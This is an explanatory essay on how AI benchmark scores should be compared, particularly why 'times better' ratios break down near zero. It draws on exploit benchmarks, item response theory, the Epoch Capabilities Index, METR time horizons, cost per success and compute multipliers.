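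The foundation released a few of the games early in a preview competition and used the AI results to guide the final design. The winner, a small neural network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58%. The leading language models scored below 1% at the full launch, although the games were different.

Designers can also design a new test for the strongest model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public benchmark had been hard enough to measure what Claude Mythos Preview could do. They welcomed two harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Any test hard enough to measure the strongest model is likely to leave weaker models near zero on its hardest parts, and the two benchmarks deal with this in different ways.

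### Grading an exploit in stages

Many security benchmarks record only whether a model succeeded. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) instead groups 16 capabilities into five stages, from running the faulty code to taking full control of the program. Lee and Brumley tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and a program checked each capability. Each model had three runs per flaw, and a stage counted as reached if any run reached it.

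The table shows the number of flaws on which three of Anthropic's models reached each stage.

| Stage | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 | Ratio of Mythos Preview to Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Triggering the flaw | 37 | 24 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Limited control inside a protected area | 35 | 12 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Access beyond the protected area | 21 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
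| Full control | 18 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5 would both score zero on a test that recorded only full control. The stages show that Opus 4.7 got much further, gaining limited control on 12 flaws, though it never got out of the protected area.

Lee and Brumley repeated the test with a harness that prompts a model to keep going if it stops early or gets stuck. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview took full control on 21 of the 41 flaws, and the other eight models never did. But GPT-5.5 succeeded on one flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's own coding software, so its zero came partly from the harness.

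The prompting had mixed effects at the lower stages. It raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained limited control from 13 to 22, and raised Kimi K2.6's number from 0 to 3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's number fell from 16 to 8, while technical failures that cut its runs short roughly tripled.

The zeros at the top stage are still fairly good evidence of a real gap. Mythos Preview's successes show that the task was possible in the standard harness. Running out of turns generally wasn't why the other models failed, since many stopped making progress with much of their allowance left. The evidence is much weaker for any single flaw, because three failed runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. The grader also rejects an exploit unless it works in three randomized trials in a row, so a model that scores zero may still have written exploits that work some of the time.

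### Two ways to count a successful exploit

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 engine and the Linux kernel. A model receives an input that triggers a flaw and must turn it into an exploit that retrieves a secret code, usually within two hours. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model retrieves the code and a second AI model judges that it used the intended flaw. Retrieving the code through another, perhaps easier, flaw does not count.

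Cheng and colleagues report the results under this rule and the total number of codes retrieved by any route. Subtracting the first from the second gives the number of successes that the stricter rule excludes.

| What counts | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Score difference | Score ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended flaw only | 157 | 15 | 15.8 points | 10.5 |
| Any route | 226 | 36 | 21.2 points | 6.3 |
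| Other routes only | 69 | 21 | 5.3 points | 3.3 |

Mythos Preview's lead is smaller as a ratio but larger as a difference under the looser rule than under the strict one. The strict rule excludes more than half of Opus 4.6's successes but less than a third of Mythos Preview's. If Opus 4.6 had found all 36 of its codes by other routes, it would have scored zero under the strict rule and the ratio would have been undefined, even though it would have broken into 36 programs.

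The strict rule suits a researcher who wants to know whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. Someone defending a computer would care more about the looser count, since a break-in does the same damage whichever flaw the attacker used.

Zeros reappear when the results are divided by type of software. On the Linux flaws, GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times, Mythos Preview 12 times, Opus 4.6 once and the newer Opus 4.7 never. Opus 4.7 also succeeded less often than Opus 4.6 overall, 7 times against 15. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each problem, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its zero on Linux may be due as much to stopping early as to a lack of skill.

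## Whether ability has a zero point

Even when a test is free of these faults and both models score above zero, the ratio of their scores may not equal the ratio of their abilities. Premise 3 puts scores on a scale where ratios have meaning, which is correct for the number of problems solved. But "better" refers to an ability that people infer from that number, and most ways of measuring ability have no natural zero.

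### Four types of scale

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens divided measurement scales into four types, which differ in how much we can change the numbers without losing information about what they describe.

| Type | Allowed changes to the numbers | Example | Comparisons with meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any relabelling that keeps different things apart | product codes | same or different |
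| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | finishing places in a race | also higher or lower |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | degrees Celsius | also ratios of differences |
| Ratio | multiplying by a positive number | length | also "twice as much" |

A statement about measurements therefore has meaning only if it stays true under every change that the scale allows. "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" does not, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. Comparisons of differences do stay true. For example, the rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice the rise from 10 °C to 15 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees. Ratios of temperatures need a scale that starts at absolute zero, such as the Kelvin scale, where the ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C is 1.04.

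Critics object that Stevens defined measurement too loosely. He accepted any consistent rule for assigning numbers, but such a rule can assign numbers to something that doesn't come in amounts. A British scientific committee had already argued that psychologists could not measure the strength of sensations, because nobody can add two sensations together the way one adds two lengths by laying rods end to end.

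The best reply came in the 1960s from the theory of conjoint measurement. Mathematicians proved that if two factors together determine an outcome, and the order of the outcomes meets certain conditions, both factors have interval scales, without anyone having to add amounts of either one. Ability and difficulty could be such a pair, since together they determine the chance of success. One condition is that a model with a better chance than another on one problem has a better chance on all of them. Stevens's types are therefore still useful, but researchers need evidence before they assign ability to one of them.

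### Solved problems and ability

The number of problems solved has a true zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) gives a human example of why this doesn't carry over to ability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, it would be absurd to call the first 50% better at maths.

Changing the questions on the test can change the ratio of the scores without changing either person's ability. Adding ten easy questions that both people can answer would make the scores 16 and 14, a ratio of 1.14. Removing the questions that the second person got right would reduce that person's score to zero and make the ratio undefined, as filtering a benchmark can.

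Score differences have a similar weakness. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of about 300 hard mathematics problems, where a jump of 20 percentage points means about 60 more solved problems. The new model may be much better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that those problems all require. According to the article, such scores are adequate for rough rankings and for recording milestones, but not for judging how large an improvement was.

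Some abilities have a scale. Speed is distance divided by time, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Lewis points out that footballing ability has no such scale. We can time footballers' sprints, but a great footballer doesn't run ten times as fast as an ordinary professional, and footballing ability isn't proportional to speed.

### Item response theory

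Psychologists developed item response theory, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains, to distinguish a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply a common version of it to language models. The chance that a model solves a problem is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The discrimination, a, determines how steeply the chance rises with ability. Nobody observes θ directly. Researchers estimate it from which problems a model solves.

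The formula is simpler in log-odds, which equal *a*(θ − *b*), so each extra unit of ability raises a model's log-odds of solving the problem by *a*. In the invented example below, model E has an ability of 1 and model F an ability of 2.

| Problem | a | b | E's success rate | F's success rate | Score ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | −1 | 88% | 95% | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 50% | 73% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
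| Hard | 1 | 3 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Hard, with higher discrimination | 2 | 3 | 1.8% | 12% | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Since 2 is twice 1, it is tempting to call F twice as able as E. But suppose we add 10 to both abilities and to every difficulty. The formula uses only the difference between the two, and

a((θ + 10) − (b + 10)) = a(θ − b)

so every success rate in the table stays the same. F's ability is now 12 and E's is 11, which would make F 9% more able. If we subtract 1 instead, F has an ability of 1 and E has an ability of 0, and F is "infinitely" more able. No test result could show which version is right, because all three make identical predictions.

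We can also multiply every ability and difficulty by the same positive number, provided we divide every discrimination by it. These are the changes that an interval scale allows. On this theory, ability has no zero, and "twice as able" has no more meaning than "twice as hot" in degrees Celsius.

IQ also has an arbitrary zero point. Psychologists set the average at 100 by convention, and Lewis notes that if they had set it at 0, anyone above average would be "infinitely" smarter than the average person.

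### Estimating the ability of a model that fails everything

If a model fails every problem, this theory seems to give it an ability of minus infinity. The usual estimate of ability is the value of θ that makes the observed results most likely. If ten problems each have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 0 would fail all ten only 0.1% of the time, compared with 28% at −2, 94% at −5 and 99.95% at −10. Lower abilities always fit the results better, so the estimate is minus infinity.

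A model that fails all ten problems gets an estimate of minus infinity, however easy or hard the problems are. This is true of a weak model that fails ten school exercises and of a strong model that fails ten unsolved research problems. The estimate shows only that the model solved none of the problems in the attempts it made.

Such failures also provide little information about ability. The usual measure of a problem's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the problem's discrimination and P is the model's chance of solving it. For a given a, this is highest when P is 50%. If P is 0.1%, it would take about 250 problems to learn as much as from one equally discriminating problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving.

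One way to keep the estimate finite is to use a prior that makes extremely low abilities unlikely. Hofmann and colleagues do this when they estimate a new model's ability. The table gives the estimates for a model that fails every problem, using two bell-shaped priors centred on an ability of 0 and the same difficulties and discriminations as before.

| Problems, all failed | Narrow prior (standard deviation 1) | Wide prior (standard deviation 3) |
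|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.6 | −3.3 |
| 100 | −3.4 | −5.2 |
| 1,000 | −5.2 | −7.1 |

The width of the prior affects the estimate about as much as a tenfold increase in the number of failures does. As with adding a half to each count, the result is finite but depends largely on the analyst's choice.

Adding easier problems is a better remedy because it provides more evidence. Suppose all 100 problems in the example of models A, B and C have a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. B's score of 5% gives it an ability of −2.9, C's score of 60% gives it 0.4, and A's score of zero gives it minus infinity. Now suppose A also attempts problems with a difficulty of −6 and solves half of them. Its ability is then about −6, so it would be expected to solve about one in 400 of the original problems. B is now 3.1 units above A and C is 6.4 units above it, so they no longer look equally superior to A.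 This assumes that the same ability determines success on both sets of problems.

Models that all score zero on one test can differ widely in ability. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, seven model versions have a FrontierMath score that rounds to 0%. On OTIS Mock AIME, an easier mathematics test, the same seven score between 4% and 32%.

### The best case for ratios

There is one version of item response theory in which a ratio does have meaning. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed it in 1960, and it assumes that every problem has the same discrimination. If we set that discrimination to 1, a model's odds of solving a problem are

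P/(1 − P) = exp(θ)/exp(b)

We can call exp(θ) the model's strength. When we compare two models on the same problem, exp(b) cancels out, so the ratio of their odds equals the ratio of their strengths. E's strength is 2.7 and F's is 7.4, so F's odds are 7.4/2.7 ≈ 2.7 times E's on every problem, as the first three rows of the table showed.

Strength passes the meaningfulness test because adding 10 to every ability multiplies every strength by the same number, which leaves the ratio between the two strengths at 2.7. Strength also has a true zero, since a model with zero strength would fail every problem, however easy. A model that is twice as strong as another has twice the odds of solving each problem.

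This is the strongest defence of premise 3, but it doesn't justify "infinitely better". Under Rasch's assumption, a model that can solve even one easy problem has a strength above zero, so it has some chance of solving any harder problem. Any stronger model is then better by a finite factor, even on a test where the weaker one scored zero.

The same mathematics works for games. Elo ratings in chess are logarithms of strength, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of winning. Strength has a true zero, although the ratings do not. Lewis doubts that even ratios of strength measure how good a player is. The best chess engines would never lose to a human, which would make them infinitely stronger by this measure. Much of that record comes from never making a clear mistake. Lewis argues that avoiding mistakes is part of being good at chess but perhaps should not count for nearly everything.

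Rasch's assumption also fails on many tests. In the last row of the table, where the discrimination is 2, F has 7.4 times E's odds instead of 2.7 times, so no single ratio describes the two models. The assumption often fails because tasks have many steps. For the earlier pair of models, which get 50% and 90% of steps right, the odds ratio is 9 on a one-step task, 45 on a five-step task and about 145,000 on a 20-step task.

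Guessing also breaks Rasch's assumption, because it raises the weaker model's success rate on hard problems. Differences in what models are good at break it as well. On OTIS Mock AIME, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% and Mistral Medium 3 scored 32%. On FrontierMath, Claude scored 2% and Mistral's score rounded to zero. Under Rasch's assumption, the model with better odds on one test should have better odds on the other. But the FrontierMath scores reflect only a handful of solved problems, so luck may explain part of the reversal.

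Designers could build a test from problems with equal discrimination, although it would take a lot of work. Lewis objects that such a test would still measure only the odds of answering test questions correctly. A model with 1,000 times another model's odds on a representative set of programming problems need not be 1,000 times better at programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses item response theory to compare models that were never run on the same test. Its *Overview* describes an index that combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The index treats each benchmark as if it were one large problem with its own difficulty and slope, Epoch AI's term for discrimination.

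Scores from models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulties. Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. By the formula, its ability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1 unit below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. If a second model took only the old test, a third took only the new one, and both scored 50%, the third is 3 units more able than the second. Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from every available score.

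Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the statistical method can't handle a score of exactly 0, so Epoch AI replaces any score below 0.1% with 0.1%. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The second rule matters more because it ensures that no model's estimate depends on zeros alone.

Estimates for very weak models are still imprecise. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, which include older models with fewer scores, OPT-1.3B has an index value of 50, with an interval from 10 to 119. The seven model versions that scored 0% on FrontierMath have values from 127 to 134.

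The numbers on the index are a convention. Epoch AI stretches and shifts its results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, put zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. GPT-5 scored 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale (2.65 against 1.81), compared with 15% higher on the index.

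Comparisons of differences change much less from one scale to another. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 2.0 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 2 on the original scale, and it is also 2.0 times on the index, although Epoch AI had refitted the data in between.

If model G has an index value of 169 and model H has 174, H's value is 3% higher. That percentage depends on where we put the zero, so we can't conclude from it that H is 3% more able.

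| Model placed at zero | Model G | Model H | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the published index) | 169 | 174 | 1.03 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39 | 44 | 1.13 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 24 | 1.26 | 5 |
| Model G | 0 | 5 | undefined | 5 |

A five-point difference is always a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, or about four months of progress at the rate that Epoch AI measured up to December 2025. A gain of that size would raise a model's expected score from 50% to 60% on WeirdML, a machine learning test with a slope of 0.08, and from 50% to 74% on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark with a slope of 0.21.

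Epoch AI says the absolute values on its scale are meaningless on their own. But it regards the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis disputes even that. The S-shaped curve in the formula determines which differences count as equal. With a slope of 1, it treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A straight line would make the first gain about 1.5 times the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, flattened at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the benchmark scores about as well. If the data can't determine the shape of the curve, the index is more reliable for the order of the models than for the distances between them. Lewis accepts that changing the curve would barely alter the broad pattern. It would matter more for comparing two small improvements.

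Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe what a model can do. Claude models scored higher than the method predicted on a programming benchmark. On a benchmark that uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models scored higher.

### Fluid Benchmarking

An ability scale can be useful without a zero. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with their method, Fluid Benchmarking, which changes both how a test is scored and which problems each model gets. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every problem in six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models. They then used the method to test six other models at 61 to 94 points each during training.

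The method gives every model the same first problem. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability, then chooses the problem that would reveal the most about a model at that level. Weak models therefore get easier problems, which makes a score of zero much less likely.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version that scored ability on randomly chosen problems, to separate the effects of the two changes. They judged validity by how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. The table gives the average error in rank and a measure of how much scores fluctuated during training. Lower is better for both.

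| Method | Rank error, 10 problems | Rank error, 100 problems | Fluctuation, 10 problems | Fluctuation, 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems, percentage correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 29.0 | 19.8 |
| Random problems, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 18.2 | 17.8 |
| Chosen problems, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 6.1 |

With 100 problems, using ability scores instead of percentages cut the rank error by more than a third, and choosing the problems rather than drawing them at random reduced it only a little further. Most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing the problems. With 500 random problems, ability scores fluctuated slightly more than percentages did.

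Ability scores predict better partly because they give less weight to problems with low discrimination, many of which have wrong answers in the answer key. A random set of 100 problems from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled problems on average, while the sets that Fluid Benchmarking chose contained 0.01.

The method can also detect progress that percentage scores don't show. In the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose and fell without a clear trend, but its ability, as estimated from chosen problems, kept rising.

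Fluid Benchmarking still can't measure ability beyond the range of the models used to set it up. The method assigns the same maximum difficulty to every problem that none of the 102 models solved. A much better model would quickly reach those problems, and the method could not rank them by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the difficulties regularly with results from newer models.

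## Measures on which "times better" makes sense

Minutes, dollars and computing operations have a true zero, whether or not ability does. Researchers can compare models by the length of the tasks they complete, the cost of each success or the computing needed to reach a given result, and "twice as much" has a clear meaning for all three. But a ratio of minutes or dollars is not a ratio of ability, and calculating it can still require dividing by zero if the baseline is weak enough.

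### Time horizon

METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long skilled people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is not the time the model spends working, since models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

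METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it uses estimates.
2. The model makes six attempts at each task.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
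4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and k the steepness of the curve, the predicted success rate is

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

The table applies this to three invented models, with k set to 1.

| Human time for the task | Horizon of 6 seconds | Horizon of 1 hour | Horizon of 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
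| 1 minute | 9% | 98% | 99% |
| 15 minutes | 0.7% | 80% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 0.04% | 20% | 33% |

On a test of 100 four-hour tasks, the model with the six-second horizon would almost certainly score zero, and the score ratio would be undefined. Its horizon is above zero only because METR also sets tasks that take people a few seconds, and the model solves some of those. For the same reason, METR could give GPT-2, a model from 2019, a horizon of about two seconds. The ratio between the horizons of the one-hour and six-second models is still defined, and it is 600.

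Including very short tasks lowers the floor but doesn't remove it. If a model failed every task, even the shortest, its estimated horizon would shrink toward zero, for the same reason that item response theory gives such a model an ability of minus infinity. If a model succeeded at every task, the estimate would grow without limit, which would show only that the tasks were too short to measure its horizon.

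### METR's estimates near the upper limit

The leading models METR has tested have come close to that upper limit. In January 2026 METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that it can't reliably measure anything longer with those tasks.

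Near the limit, choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones, so it changed the ratios between new and old models.

METR published new results in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The new collection includes much longer tasks than the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. A 40-hour week is 3.3 times the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6, but it is also within the interval for that estimate, so the multiple is very uncertain.

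In one respect, ratios between horizons are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the error is the same for every task, it multiplies every horizon by the same factor, which cancels when we divide one horizon by another. Doubling times, which depend on such ratios, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects only the long tasks would not cancel. For example, if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short relative to the others.

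### Twice the horizon and twice the ability

A model with twice the horizon can handle tasks twice as long at the same success rate. In the table, doubling the horizon from one hour to two raises the success rate on one-hour tasks from 50% to 67%, a factor of 1.3, and on four-hour tasks by a factor of 1.7. The odds of success double at every task length, but only because k is 1 for both models.

METR fits a separate curve for each model, so two models can have the same horizon but different values of k. Suppose both have a horizon of 16 hours, with k equal to 1 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The first succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and the second succeeds 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. The first model is no better than the second by METR's usual measure, but four times better by the horizon at 80% success.

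*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains that even "80% success" has two reasonable meanings: 80% success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a random task of that length. These differ because a model's success varies widely among tasks that take people equally long. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

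Equal multiples of the horizon may also represent unequal gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

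Lewis objects more generally to treating the horizon as proportional to ability. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had one of about five. If ability were proportional to those hours, the seven-hour gain would exceed all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with how hard they find it. Steady gains in the difficulty of the tasks a model can do would then make its horizon grow exponentially.

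The tasks are also mostly well-specified software problems, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons at 80% success with data on work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap were constant, it would not change the ratios between models, but Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted.

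Researchers can also measure how much time a better model saves its users. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program for training models, using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This ratio needs a baseline that makes some progress. If the Opus 4.6 users had achieved nothing in eight hours, the Fable 5 users would have matched them in zero hours, and the ratio would be undefined.

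### Cost per success

If each attempt costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, a success takes 1/p attempts on average and costs

c/p

In the Firefox test, Opus 4.6 produced a full exploit in 0.8% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 72.4%. If an attempt with either model costs $10, a success costs $1,250 with Opus 4.6 and $13.81 with Mythos Preview. The ratio of these costs is 90.5, the same as the ratio of the models' scores, because the price per attempt is equal.

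| Price of an attempt, Opus 4.6 | Price of an attempt, Mythos Preview | Cost per success, Opus 4.6 | Cost per success, Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $1,250 | $13.81 | 90.5 |
| $10 | $50 | $1,250 | $69.06 | 18.1 |
| $1 | $10 | $125 | $13.81 | 9.1 |
| $0.10 | $10 | $12.50 | $13.81 | 0.9 |

These prices are invented, but they show how a model that is 90 times worse by score can be the better buy. The calculation assumes that checking an attempt is free. If each check takes $90 worth of someone's time, the ratio in the third row rises from 9 to 82, because the cheaper model produces far more attempts to check.

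If the baseline's true success rate is zero, its cost per success can fairly be called infinite. But a model can score zero on a test without its true rate being zero. After 250 independent failures, the rule of three puts the rate below about 1.2%, so at $10 an attempt a success costs at least about $830. If Mythos Preview's rate is close to 72.4% and its attempts cost the same, a success from the baseline costs at least 60 times as much as one from Mythos Preview, with no upper limit on that ratio.

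Cost per success also depends on which successes the buyer needs. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 0.1%, at $10 an attempt. If the buyer splits the attempts equally and wants any solution, the average success rate is about 25% and a success costs about $40. A buyer who needs both solutions spends an average of $20 on the first problem and $10,000 on the second. If the model can never solve the second problem, the first buyer still pays $40 per success, twice the cost of attempting only the first problem, but the second buyer's cost is infinite.

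### Money from smart contracts

A test can add up the value of a model's successes instead of counting them. Cheng and colleagues did this with SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can exploit smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. It uses 12 contracts that people exploited in reality, and the exploits were all reported after the models' training data ended. A model has to find the flaw in each contract and steal the funds in a simulation. It gets eight attempts per contract, and its best result counts.

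Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about 1.75 times the roughly $20 million the next-best model took. This ratio has a clear meaning because money has a true zero and a dollar from one contract is worth the same as a dollar from another. But a model that exploited none of the contracts would earn nothing, and the ratio of Mythos Preview's revenue to that model's would be undefined.

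A few large contracts can dominate the total. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the gap to Mythos Preview being the only model to exploit all 12 contracts. No other model exploited makina, and only Opus 4.7 also exploited truebit. If one contract held $15 million and the other 11 held $20 million between them, a model that exploited all 12 would earn 1.75 times as much as a model that missed only the large one. By number of contracts, the ratio would be 12/11, or 1.09. If the test left out the large contract, the two models would tie.

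The other models' failures on makina are also weak evidence that they could never exploit it, because eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. Exchange rates affect the ratio too, since Cheng and colleagues converted each contract's currency into dollars at the rate on the day of the real theft. If the currency in one large contract had been worth twice as much that day, the ratio would have been different even if the models had done exactly the same things.

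### Compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is the amount of computing an old training method needs to reach a result, divided by the amount a new method needs. If the old method needs ten times as much, the multiplier is 10. Computing has a true zero, so ratios of it make sense. The multiplier can be finite even if the old method's current model scores zero on a test, as long as a larger version would catch up.

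The old method might never match the new one, however much computing it uses. Suppose that with C units of computing, the new method's error rate is 50%/√C and the old method's is 10% + 40%/√C. Both rates are 50% at C = 1, but the old method's can never fall below 10%.

| Computing used by the new method | Its error rate | Computing the old method needs to match it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
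| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 12.5% | 256 | 16 |
| 24 | 10.2% | about 37,600 | about 1,600 |
| 25 | 10% | no amount is enough | unbounded |

In this case "infinitely" describes something real, since the old method would fail no matter how much computing it used. But researchers can't observe a method with unlimited computing, so they infer where its error levels off from training runs of limited size. Very large multipliers are the most sensitive to that inference.

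The multiplier can also grow without either method levelling off. If the old method's error falls as C^(−0.05) and the new method's as C^(−0.06), the old method needs C^1.2 units to match the new one at C units. The multiplier is 10 when the new method uses 100,000 units and 100 when it uses 10 billion. One multiplier applies at every scale only if the two exponents are equal.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) concluded that changes in these exponents had contributed very little to progress. Letting the exponents change over time barely improved the fit to published results, so its main estimates left such changes out. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) instead estimated that two major advances had brought much larger gains at larger scales. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers that language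 models now use. The other was a new rule for dividing computing between a model's size and its training data.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total efficiency improved tens of thousands of times for developers who increased their computing along with the leading companies. Developers who stayed small gained far less. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline researchers choose, so a multiplier should be reported with its scale, just as a score ratio should be reported with its test.

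*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this finding as conclusive and illustrates it with an extreme case. If A is the quality of the training methods and T the amount of computing, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 gives a developer with 50 units of computing nothing, because T was already the smaller number. A developer with 1,000 units gets ten times the capability, and would have needed ten times the computing to get it with the old methods. The same work also suggests a reason for the pattern. Developers were expanding their computing rapidly, so they may have looked for methods that work best at large scale.

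### Ability measured in bits

Two proposals from 2026 try to put ability itself on a ratio scale. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test, in which test-takers continue sequences. One sequence lists countries clockwise around the Mediterranean, starting with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia. A sequence qualifies for the test only if every simple rule that fits it gives the same continuation. For example, a, b, b, c, c does not qualify, because the next letter could be c or d.

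The difficulty of a problem depends on how much information it takes to specify the rule and how long the rule takes to run. A language model serves as the reference machine. If t is the visible sequence and p is a prompt that makes the machine produce the right continuation, the difficulty in bits is the smallest value of

c(p|t) + log₂ τ(p|t)

where c is the cost of the prompt and τ is the number of tokens that the machine processes. The cost depends on how predictable the prompt is. If the machine gives its three words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/32, they cost 3, 2 and 5 bits. If the machine then uses 64 tokens, that adds 6 bits, for a total of 16.

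A systematic search for the rule would take up to about 2^16, or 65,536, steps. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 32-bit problem is twice as difficult as a 16-bit one on this scale but takes 65,536 times as much searching. "Twice the ability" in bits is therefore a far larger claim than twice the computing.

Hernández-Orallo assigns each model an ability of zero or more in these units. In a test of 12 models, success fell as difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79), and the models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test also included problems well beyond the strongest model's ability. Hernández-Orallo could estimate the difficulty of these problems without waiting for a model to solve them.

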